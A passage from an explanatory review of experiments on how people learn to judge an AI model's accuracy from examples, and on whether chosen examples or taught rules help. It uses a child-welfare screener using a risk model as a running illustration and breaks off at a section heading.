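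Rounding may explain some of the unchanged answers. Halfway through a task, a person with an n₀ of 10 and an estimate of 80% should raise the estimate by only about 1 point after the assistant answers correctly, and many people would not bother to move a slider by so little. But rounding probably doesn't explain all of them. Participants who never changed an estimate in 30 trials began about 30 points away from the assistant's true accuracy, on average, and were no closer at the end of a task. The others began equally far off but ended 21 points away, on average. Participants changed their estimates most often in the first three trials of a task, about 37% of the time, compared with around 30% later.

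In the original analysis, participants who thought the assistant was more accurate were more likely to let it answer. Raising that belief from 50% to 80% multiplied the estimated odds of delegating by about 1.7. Participants who were more confident in their own ability were less likely to delegate. People whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy lags behind the evidence will therefore also tend to delegate too much or too little.

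### Carrying a belief into the next task

People may also carry over an estimate from an earlier task. Biswas and colleagues found that participants who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, even though the assistant's accuracy differed greatly between tasks. The researchers regard this as a failure to start afresh.

It could also mean that some people give high ratings to everything. When the researchers compared answers only within each person, the link shrank to 0.4 points per 10 and was no longer statistically significant, but this test is weak because each person changed task only twice. The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. Each additional 10 points of accuracy in the previous task raised the next starting estimate by 0.9 points, so participants who came from the 90% task started about 5 points higher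 than those who came from the 30% task. The carry-over therefore seems real but small.

Carrying over an estimate of a model's accuracy from one task to another may be reasonable, since doing well at one task is some evidence of doing well at another. It becomes a problem if an agency trains its screeners on easy referrals and then has them use the model on hard ones, because they would start the hard cases with too high an estimate and revise it slowly.

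### Early experiments with a visual question-answering model

The first experiments on teaching people a model's behaviour from examples used an early system that answered questions about photographs. It was right about 62% of the time and had some odd tendencies, such as sometimes giving the main colour of the whole picture when asked the colour of a small object. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), 88 people with no experience of the system predicted that it would answer correctly 75% of the time. They were especially optimistic about counting, which it did badly.

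The researchers then tested whether familiarisation helped. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger set of conditions. Each participant saw 100 images, all with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" Some did error prediction, and others did forward prediction, choosing from the system's 1,000 possible answers. For the first 50 images, one group was told after each guess what the system had done, while another group got no feedback. The last 50 images were the test, and nobody got feedback on them.

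| | No feedback | Feedback on 50 images | Simple strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error prediction | 63% | 76% | 58% (always say "right") |
| Forward prediction | 21% | 51% | 31% (always give the system's most common answer to that question) |

Feedback helped with both, but helped more with forward prediction. People learned that the system nearly always answered "no" to "Is it raining?" and answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than a clock time. They also beat the simple strategy by 20 points, so they must have learned which images led to which answers. However, each participant had the same question in training and testing, which made it easier to apply what they had learned.

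Since forward prediction requires no outcomes, an agency can give its screeners this kind of feedback immediately.

Grouping the examples did not help. In the 2017 experiments, some participants trained on sets of 4 to 16 images to which the system had given the same answer. They guessed more answers correctly during training than participants who trained on single images (69% against 49%), but fewer when tested on single images (42% against 51%). Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that looking for what the images in a group had in common distracted people from the details of each image.

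The researchers also tried three kinds of explanation: the system's confidence in its five leading answers, and two kinds of map showing which parts of the image had influenced it. In the 2018 paper, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from any of them, whether participants saw them in training, in the test or both. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there. The 2017 comparisons had only two people per question in each condition, or 14 people in all, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit.

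A more recent experiment shows one reason why explanations might fail to help. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI system would classify wavy lines. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and a coloured highlight marked the stretch that supposedly mattered. Participants had 20 trials with feedback and then 20 without. The researchers varied how much of the highlight covered the right stretch:

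| Share of highlight in the right place | Accuracy in the test (guessing = 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 63% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 53% |

During training, only the group with fully correct highlights did measurably better than guessing, from about the seventh trial onwards. They averaged 69%, but some predicted very well while others were still close to guessing. Only 14 of the 51 could describe the actual pattern afterwards. The experiment had no group without highlights, so it cannot show how much a correct highlight adds, but it does show that a highlight that is 30% out of place is nearly useless. Users of real explanation methods seldom know how accurate the explanations are.

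People in the older experiments also had more errors to learn from than they would with a good modern model. The system was wrong on about 42% of the images used for error prediction, so 50 examples contained around 21 errors.

### Sessions of 5, 15 and 50 examples

The table below uses the learning curves to roughly compare sessions of three lengths. The first two columns of results come from the dots experiment. The figures for 5 and 50 examples are averages over the first and last ten trials, respectively, and those for 15 examples are interpolated between them, assuming that the log-odds of a right judgement rise steadily. The other two columns are for the screener described earlier, who expects a model to be right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen ten cases, when its true accuracy is 40%. They show what her estimate should be after a typical run of cases, and what it would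 be if she changed it by half as much.

| Examples with feedback | Telling right from wrong, three ordinary groups | Telling right from wrong, reversed group | Ideal estimate of accuracy | Estimate at half the ideal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55–62% | 42% | 60% | 65% |
| 15 | about 65–70% | about 49% | 52% | 61% |
| 50 | 86–88% | 69% | 45% | 58% |

Five examples are enough to show someone what the model's output looks like, and perhaps to reveal a very simple habit such as always answering "no", but too few to teach them when to believe it. Even with a single, nearly perfect cue, people did only a little better than guessing after five examples, and someone who began with the wrong idea would barely have changed their estimate.

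Participants in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* rated 15 skin-lesion predictions. That many examples might be enough for a person to start using one strong and intuitive cue. If the cue works in an unexpected direction, most people would still be guessing, or doing worse than guessing, after 15 examples. The screener's estimate would be 9 points above the ideal estimate, which would itself be 12 points too high because of her starting belief.

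With 50 examples, people can learn one clear cue well, and just over half can learn it even when it is the opposite of what they expected. The 58% estimate in the last row is less certain, because its experiment had only ten trials per task and people might catch up over a longer session. People can also learn less from the same number of examples if the model is seldom wrong. A screener would need about 125 cases from a model that is right 80% of the time, or about 250 from one that is right 90% of the time, to see as many errors as participants did in the dots experiment.

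## What do people conclude about cases they have not seen?

The screener's ten worked examples, all past cases, help her only if she can draw conclusions from them about referrals she has not seen. She may know nothing about which strengths and weaknesses go together in a model, but she has years of practice at judging people. In several experiments, people seem to have judged AI systems much as they judge other people.

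### Judging ability from one answer

An examiner who wants to know how good a student is considers how hard the questions were. Item response theory, which test designers use to score exams, gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty. In one common version:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong (ability 2) or weak (ability 0). A strong student gets 95% of easy questions right (difficulty −1) and 50% of hard ones (difficulty 2), while a weak student gets 73% and 12%. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of seeing a single answer:

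| Observed answer | Chance that the student is strong | Chance of getting another hard question right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 31% |
| Hard question, right | 81% | 43% |
| Easy question, right | 57% | 33% |
| Hard question, wrong | 36% | 26% |
| Easy question, wrong | 15% | 18% |

People change their estimate of ability most when they see a success on a hard question or a failure on an easy one. This works for judging other people because people usually learn easy things before hard ones, so someone who can answer a hard question can almost always answer an easy one.

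A language model that answers a hard question correctly may still fail an easier one. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give the example of Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023. It correctly answered an economics question about income, spending and saving, but failed an arithmetic exercise that used only single-digit numbers. People who saw a correct answer to the economics question became more confident that the model would get the arithmetic right. That would have been a safe conclusion about a student, but the economics answer is weaker evidence about a model. It is still some evidence, because better models tend to get more of both kinds of question right.

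Risk models can differ from their users in a similar way. Suppose the screener's model uses only administrative records. A caller's description of a bruised baby makes the decision to refer easy for her, but the model can't use it. A family with 14 earlier reports may take her an hour to understand, while the model handles it as well as any other case. If she sees the model get the complicated family right, she may trust it on the baby's case too. The experiments below tested language models and similar systems, so applying their results to screeners and risk models is an inference.

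### A large measurement of generalisation

Vafa and colleagues made the first large measurement of how people generalise about language models. Participants recruited online estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions. The researchers did not name the model, so participants could judge it only by the one answer they saw.

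The researchers call the rule that turns an observed answer into a new expectation the human generalisation function. If b(x) is a person's belief that the model will get question x right, and b(x | x′) is the belief after seeing its answer to question x′, then:

belief change = b(x | x′) − b(x)

The questions came from 79 tasks that developers use to test language models, ranging from law and chemistry exams to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's beliefs. To find pairs that did, the researchers collected the data in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. They ended up with 18,972 examples.

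People's generalisations were fairly predictable. BERT distinguished the pairs of questions that changed people's beliefs from those that did not with an AUC of 0.81. A simple predictor given only whether the observed answer was right reached 0.60, and one also given whether both questions came from the same task reached 0.69. BERT must therefore have learned further regularities in how people relate questions to each other. For example, it predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would affect beliefs about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television comedy would not affect beliefs about arithmetic. It also predicted belief changes more often after wrong answers (46%) than after right ones (32%).

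The figure of 0.81 is probably higher than it would be for ordinary cases. The researchers took the test pairs from the top and bottom 1% of BERT's ranking, and such extreme cases should be easier to predict.

### How a more capable model can do worse

People can generalise predictably and still be wrong. Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models, one that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The second is better because it can do everything the first can and more.

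Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. She works out that the first model can only do arithmetic, so she gives it only the arithmetic questions, and it gets all 100 right. She sees the second model succeed at advanced calculus, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong. She does better with the second model if wrong answers carry no penalty. But if each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses three, she gains 100 points with the first model and loses 100 with the second.

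To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's performance. When the model was right, the score was the person's belief b. When it was wrong, the score was α × (1 − b), where α is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. They divided the total by the highest possible score. A user with this α should give the model a question only if b is at least α/(1 + α), by the same reasoning as the agency's threshold for investigating a referral.

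They tested eight models: Alpaca 7B, StripedHyena Nous 7B, Mistral Instruct 7B, three sizes of Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows three of them.

| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 scored best of the eight models. At the 99% threshold, it scored worst, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored best. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on how doubtful people were about questions the model got wrong. The researchers attribute the result to people seeing a large model succeed and becoming too confident about the questions it will fail.

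The evidence that this happened with GPT-4 is weak. The best and worst scores at the 99% threshold differ by only 0.013, and each comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance could explain the difference. The beliefs in this part of the work were also BERT's estimates of what people would think, not answers from people who had seen GPT-4's work. There is stronger evidence that the estimated beliefs were poor for every model. By a rough calculation from the scores, people would have given each of the eight models, on average, a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering questions that it went on to get wrong.

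All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Newer models fail on different questions, so the ranking in the table is out of date. People's habits of generalising may last longer, and later experiments have examined them more closely.

### Projecting human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for an AI system. They used 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly. Its accuracy was unrelated to human difficulty, and it failed about a fifth of the questions whether they were easy or hard for people.

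The 911 participants who predicted the model's performance instead expected about a 90% chance of a correct answer on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. For every 10-percentage-point increase in a question's difficulty for humans, they lowered their estimate by about 3 points. Another group, which predicted the performance of a randomly chosen person, lowered theirs by nearly 7.

This was a sensible first guess, since the participants had not yet seen ChatGPT do any mathematics, but they also used human difficulty to interpret new evidence. Participants saw ChatGPT's answer to one easy or one hard question, then revised their estimate for a different, hard question. A correct answer raised the estimate by about 13 points more if the question they saw was hard than if it was easy, while a wrong answer lowered it by about 5 points more if the question was easy. These are rough figures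 from the fitted slopes, and they follow the pattern in the examiner's table for a student. The difficulty of the observed question should have made no difference for ChatGPT, because its accuracy did not depend on human difficulty.

The researchers ran a longer experiment, with two kinds of problem, to test whether more examples would correct the mistake. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants chose either a person or the AI to solve each of 60 practice problems, and saw whether their choice succeeded. They then decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 if the AI solved everything.

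Someone who thinks in terms of a single ability will have trouble finding the best way to use an AI. If she sees it beat people on hard problems, she concludes that it has more ability than they do and expects it to beat them on easy problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their mathematical model, a person who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI ends up using it for everything or for nothing. If she doesn't use it, she never sees the results that might change her mind.

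To vary how much people projected, the researchers gave 59 participants an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. Another 58 used the same system as a "black box" with no human features. After the practice problems, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. Fewer of the Morgan group chose the best plan (55%, compared with 73%). So most people learned where the AI was useful, but they had 60 problems to learn from, and the two kinds of problem were in different colours.

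These groups were small, and an earlier sample of 309 people gave a less clear result. The black box again reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it did not increase the share who chose the best plan. The instructions in that version did not mention that the problems were at grade-school and high-school level, and the researchers think many participants misjudged which kind of problem people find hard.

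People also judge a chatbot's mistakes by what would be a reasonable mistake for a person. In a field experiment with a chatbot for parents, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents answers that other parents had rated as equally useless. Some were mistakes that a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat in reply to a question about which brand to buy. Others were stranger, like answering that question with a brand of baby food. After seeing the more human mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over links to articles, compared with 39% after seeing the stranger ones. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so the strangeness of a mistake was a poor guide to the chatbot's quality.

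Later work has found projection in forward prediction too. He, Shorrer and Xia (*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, 2026) asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose what they had chosen. The researchers found no sign that people with more experience of such systems projected less or predicted better. But people with more experience also differ from others in other ways, so training might still help.

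### Do errors on easy tasks do more damage?

If people judge a model as they would a person, failures on easy tasks should make them less willing to rely on it than failures on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 577 people in the United States. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

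Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and participants paid it and used the tool only if they had bid at least that much. Under this rule, the best bid is exactly what the chance is worth, so someone who expects the tool to succeed half the time and does not mind risk should bid 25 cents.

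Participants bid less the more errors they saw, with an average bid of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Taken at face value, these bids imply expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%. That is a fall of 12 points, while the success rate in the examples fell by 40 points, from 90% to 50%. The bids are only a rough guide to beliefs, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so.

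Participants bid an average of 23 cents after errors on easy tasks and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Difficulty did not matter more when there were several errors. Two other results were in the expected direction. Participants reported lower expectations of AI on a questionnaire after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones. Among those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, participants who saw five errors on easy tasks bid less than those who saw five on hard tasks, but this analysis was exploratory and the result needs to be replicated.

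Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a strange pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. The examples ran from simplest to most complex or the reverse, which made it easy to notice whether the tool failed on simple or complex diagrams. A user who knows that a tool fails on simple diagrams can plan around that as well as one who knows that it fails on complex ones.

This result may not conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux's, because the diagram experiment could have missed an effect as small as theirs. In their experiment, the difficulty of a failed question changed beliefs by only about 5 percentage points, which would be worth 2.5 cents on a reward of 50 cents. The diagram experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5 cents or more, and its result is compatible with a true difference of zero to about 3 cents. Averaging the bids may also hide what people learned.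 If participants who saw errors on easy tasks bid less for easy diagrams and more for hard ones, they would have generalised well, but their average bid might not have changed.

### One ability or several

A model's accuracy often differs between kinds of case, and a user who assumes it has a single level of ability will miss those differences. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied this by using item response theory to estimate the ability that each participant seemed to attribute to the AI, rather than estimating the AI's ability from its answers.

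In January 2023, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, divided equally among art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of another player, either an AI system or a person. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the human players on each topic. Two-thirds of the participants saw both real scores after every set, and the rest got no feedback.

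Without feedback, participants rated the AI 3.0 points higher than themselves on a score out of 12, but other people only 0.8 points higher. With feedback, their estimates improved over the first four to six sets and then changed slowly. By the end, they still rated an accurate AI system about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person. Participants paired with a weak system rated it about level with themselves, although it scored about 3 points below the average participant.

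When participants thought they had done badly on a set, they expected other people to have done badly too, but they lowered their expectations of the AI much less. They seemed to estimate other people's ability by starting from their own and adjusting it, but to form a separate estimate for the AI.

Kelly and colleagues tested whether participants credited the AI with one ability or four. They fitted a statistical model of each kind to the early estimates and used it to predict later ones. The four-ability model typically assigned a probability of 18% to the score a participant chose, compared with 16% for the one-ability model and 8% for a blind guess. So participants noticed some of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But they expected its abilities to be much more closely correlated across topics than another person's, even though the real correlations were similar.

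This led them to draw wrong conclusions from feedback. Participants paired with a weak AI system at first underestimated it on mathematics and video games and overestimated it on the other two topics. After the first round of scores, they lowered all four estimates, including the two that were already too low. This resembles the carry-over of beliefs from one task to the next, but here participants could see scores for each topic.

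In the last round, participants' estimates for the four topics were still too close together, even though they had seen the AI's scores on 36 questions in each topic. A screener who sees ten referrals split evenly between four kinds of case sees only two or three of each. If she generalises in the same way, one error about an infant could also lower her trust in the model's predictions about teenagers, even if she already trusted those too little.

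## Do chosen examples or taught rules work better than random examples?

People often draw wrong conclusions from the cases they happen to see, so a supervisor might get better results by choosing the cases or telling the screener where the model fails. In theory this can greatly reduce the number of examples needed, but the benefits in experiments with people have been small or hard to find.

### When two examples are enough

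Suppose a model scores every referral from 0 to 100 and flags those above 40. The screener sees the scores and the flags but doesn't know the threshold. If her supervisor shows her an unflagged referral with a score of 39 and a flagged one with a score of 41, she knows the threshold to within 2 points.

Random examples narrow it down much more slowly. If n referrals fall at random along the scale, the nearest one on each side of the threshold is on average about 100/(n + 1) points away. The gap in which the threshold could lie is therefore:

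expected gap ≈ 200 / (n + 1)

Nineteen random examples leave a gap of about 10 points, and it takes 99 to narrow it to 2 points, which the supervisor achieved with two chosen examples. If the screener could ask about any score, she could halve the gap with each question and would need six questions to narrow it to 2 points.

Machine teaching, the study of how to choose the smallest set of examples that teaches a learner something, often starts from this case. According to *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018), a learner needs about twice as many random examples, or one more well-chosen question, to halve the remaining error, while a teacher needs only two examples for any level of precision. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) explains that the teacher needs fewer examples because it already knows where the boundary is, while the learner has to search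 for it.

The two examples work only because the screener knows that the model uses a single threshold. Otherwise she could conclude that it flags scores between 41 and 60, or that it flagged the second family for some other reason. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) describes a teacher who knows both the truth and how the learner works. A supervisor would likewise have to know where the model fails and what the screener will conclude from each case.

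Chosen examples can also help people learn a model's failure patterns. A short session of random examples can easily miss a rare pattern, but a supervisor who knows about it can include an example.

### An algorithm for choosing examples

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents an algorithm for choosing examples that teach people when to let a model decide. The algorithm assumes that people treat a new case like similar cases they remember.

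Before any teaching, the learner has a prior rule. For instance, she might let the model decide whenever her own chance of being wrong is above a certain level. Each teaching example then adds a lesson, either "rely on the model" or "decide yourself", which applies to a region of sufficiently similar cases. If a new case falls outside every region, she uses her prior rule. If it falls inside several, she takes a vote, with each lesson weighted as follows:

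weight of a lesson = similarity to the examples that teach it / similarity to all the examples whose regions contain the case

Suppose a new referral has a similarity of 0.9 to an example that taught the screener to decide for herself, and similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two examples that taught her to rely on the model. Relying on the model gets (0.6 + 0.5)/2.0, or 55%, of the total weight, so she relies on it.

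The algorithm chooses examples from a set of past cases with known outcomes. It first works out whether the person should rely on the model in each case, which they should if the model's expected loss is no greater than their own. It then tries every case as a teaching example, with regions of different sizes, and picks the case and region size that would remove the most mistakes. It repeats this search until it has enough examples.

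Suppose example A would remove 12 of the screener's mistakes, B would remove 9 and C would remove 6. The algorithm picks A first. If A has already removed 8 of the 9 mistakes that B would remove, B would now remove only one more, so the algorithm picks C next.

The algorithm also requires a minimum share of the cases in each region to call for the same action. Mozannar and colleagues prove that, when this share is 100%, the algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reduction in mistakes possible with the best set of the same size. The proof applies to the past cases used to choose the set, and it assumes that the learner behaves as modelled.

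In each lesson, the person answers the example, then sees the correct answer, the model's answer and the recommended action. She then sees two contrasting cases from the edge of the region, which call for opposite actions, along with some features of the region. Finally, she writes a rule in her own words about when to rely on the model.

Mozannar and colleagues first tested the choice of examples on simulated learners that followed these assumptions exactly. The task was to sort images into ten categories. The learner always recognised six of the categories and guessed on the other four. With the prior rule alone, the learner and model together were right 91.0% of the time. Eight chosen examples raised this to 96.4%, and eight random ones raised it to 95.3%. Even for these ideal learners, random examples gave about 80% of the improvement that chosen ones did.

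In another simulation, the algorithm did much worse when it had no information about which cases the learner found hard. An agency using it would need records of its screeners' mistakes, preferably from before they had the model.

### What people learned from the chosen examples

The researchers then tested the method on 150 online workers in the United States, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. For each question, they could write an answer or press a button to let a simulated AI system answer. The system was always right on some of 11 topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on the others.

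One group of 50 had nine lessons from the algorithm, each on a different topic. A second group of 50 saw 18 example questions chosen with LIME, a method that estimates which words most influenced a prediction. They answered nine, wrote down what they had learned, and then looked through the other nine. The last 50 had no lessons but, unlike the other groups, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Everyone then answered 15 test questions without feedback. The AI would get seven of these right. The scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the words of an answer matched the correct answer.

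| | Lessons from the algorithm | Examples chosen with LIME | No lessons, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who stated the right lessons | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | – |
| Score on all questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions they answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

Only half of the people who had lessons from the algorithm identified the topics on which the AI was good or bad. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that were about the type of question instead of its topic. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. The pattern was easy to learn compared with those of real models, which are seldom always right or always wrong on a whole topic.

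Those who stated the right lessons scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the others in their group. Good lessons may have caused the difference, but careful readers would probably do well at both finding the pattern and answering the questions.

Even people who knew the pattern did not use it much. They scored 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI. They would have scored about 47 by leaving questions to it at random, and close to 100 by leaving it only the topics it was good at. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that participants often failed to follow their own rules.

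The experiment does not show that choosing the examples made the difference, because the LIME group also lacked the contrasting cases and the description of each region, and no group saw random examples.

### Chosen examples against random ones

An earlier experiment, reported in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), did make that comparison. It tested tutorials that taught people to spot fake hotel reviews. Half of the 1,600 reviews came from a travel site, and paid workers wrote the other half about stays they had only imagined. A simple statistical model based on word counts correctly classified 86% of new reviews. One of its clues to a fake was the word "Chicago", since people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of describing particular places.

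The researchers randomly assigned 480 people to six groups of 80. One had no training, and the others had:

- a list of guidelines taken from research papers, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives;
- ten random reviews;
- ten reviews chosen to cover as many of the model's important words as possible;
- ten reviews chosen so that important words came up again after a gap, because spaced repetition helps people remember;
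- the guidelines together with the spaced-repetition reviews.

For each training review, participants guessed whether it was fake, then saw the correct answer and the model's prediction, with the most important words highlighted. After training, they judged 20 new reviews without help.

Accuracy was about 60% after every kind of tutorial. Only the groups given random reviews or guidelines alone did significantly better than people with no training. Lai and colleagues had predicted that chosen reviews would beat random ones and that examples would beat guidelines, but neither prediction held. By a rough calculation, the experiment, with 80 people per group, could easily have missed a difference of up to about 5 percentage points, but it does rule out a large advantage for these two ways of choosing reviews.

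Participants' opinions of the tutorial did not reliably show how much they had learned. About 90% of participants given both guidelines and chosen reviews said the tutorial was useful, significantly more than in the random group, but they were no better at spotting fake reviews.

Interviews with 16 students suggest why the examples taught so little. All 12 who saw examples were confused about why the highlighted words mattered, and seven resorted to memorising words or matching patterns. Students who had the guidelines said there were too many to remember. Lai and colleagues' second experiment also highlighted important words in the new reviews, and coloured them by whether they suggested a fake. With these highlights, accuracy rose to about 70%. In a third experiment, people who saw highlights did better if they had also had a tutorial.

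These findings cover the clues the model uses but not its errors. The model had classified all ten reviews in each set of examples correctly, partly because the reviews came from its training data, where it was more accurate than on new reviews. A screener who had a session like this might learn which facts raise a risk score, but she would not see a case where the score was misleading. Her supervisor should therefore choose examples from cases outside the model's training data.

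The two methods of choosing reviews also didn't account for what participants already believed, so the experiment did not test Mozannar's algorithm. It is still an open question whether that algorithm works better than random examples with real people.

### Describing the regions in words

Only half of the participants in the 2021 study could work out the rule from examples, so the next step was to write the rule for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IntegrAI, a method that writes such rules automatically.

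Before any teaching, the method records how people decide alone and when they choose to use the AI. It then looks for regions of similar cases where these habits lead to mistakes and a different choice would do better. To describe a region, a language model compares 15 cases from inside it with five from outside. The method then finds the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description to account for both.

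In one example, the region consists of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather, but not that there were no cars, because image captions rarely mention what is missing. The method then found a busy city street at night that was close to the description, and the language model added to the description that the road was clear.

In each lesson, participants answer a question from the region and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description, the advice to use or ignore the AI, and how accurate people and the AI are in that region. At the end they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

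Mozannar and colleagues tested this on two tasks, with 50 online participants in each condition. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. Everyone who worked with the AI first received a card showing its accuracy overall and on some kinds of case. Some participants also saw live recommendations, which showed the advice for a region whenever a new case fell inside it.

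| Accuracy | Road images | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, live recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the road images, lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, which was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). On the exam questions, lessons made no measurable difference. Live recommendations alone seemed to lower accuracy there by about 5 points, but this was not significant after correction.

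It is less clear that the descriptions caused the improvement on road images. Another group, whose lessons used regions from a different method and gave feedback but no descriptions or advice, reached 80.4%. The two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, which is well within what chance could produce. Mozannar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that practice alone cannot explain the gain, because the group without descriptions did not do significantly better than people who had no lessons.

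The researchers suggest that the failure on exam questions occurred because people knew much less than the AI and because its explanations often expressed uncertainty, which already alerted people to some errors. Even when people know an answer is probably wrong, they still have to find the right one. Participants working alone got only 53% of the questions right, so advice to ignore the AI would help them on average only where the AI's accuracy was below about 53%.

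### Which patterns are worth teaching?

In 2025, Stringham and colleagues investigated which part of the method caused this failure. They first checked whether the model's errors had patterns to teach, using coverage (the share of errors that fit a pattern) and the error ratio (wrong predictions within the pattern divided by correct ones).

There is a trade-off between these two measures. The table adds two broader patterns to the earlier example of a model that is wrong on 40 of 200 referrals. Its last column shows the model's accuracy within each pattern, which is 1/(1 + error ratio).

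| Pattern | Referrals | Errors | Coverage | Error ratio | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family has just moved to the county | 24 | 12 | 30% | 1.0 | 50% |
| Family has moved in the past three years | 60 | 20 | 50% | 0.5 | 67% |
| A child is under ten | 150 | 32 | 80% | 0.27 | 79% |

The broadest pattern includes most of the errors but is useless as a warning, because a screener who ignored its predictions in all those cases would have to be right more than 79% of the time to do better than the model. For families who have just moved, she would have to be right only more than half the time. Neither measure includes the screener's ability, so a pattern can pass the 0.5 threshold that Stringham and colleagues use and still not be worth acting on. The 2023 method does account for people's ability when it is used to find regions.

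Teachable patterns did exist in the exam questions. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 had an error ratio above 0.5 in every subject. In health, two subjects passed that threshold and together covered 36.7% of its errors. The researchers also used a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, labelled by the skill each required. GPT-3.5 had five patterns there, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, had only one, which covered 11.2%. Better models may therefore have fewer patterns to teach, unless teachers accept lower error ratios.

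Next, Stringham and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could find the known patterns. A language model rated how well each generated description matched a known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and its ratings agreed closely with a person's. The simplest method, which gave GPT-4o all the errors and asked what they had in common, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5 across the sets of errors, while IntegrAI averaged between 2.4 and 3.1.

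The researchers found in their own check that a description rated 4 is usually detailed enough to teach, while one rated 3 often leaves out something important. One description rated 2 warned especially about adding and subtracting fractions, when the actual pattern was errors in multiplying and dividing them. People who learned that rule would have distrusted the model on the wrong problems. The ratings also measure only whether a method found the known patterns, not how many false ones it produced.

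### Can people use the rules they are taught?

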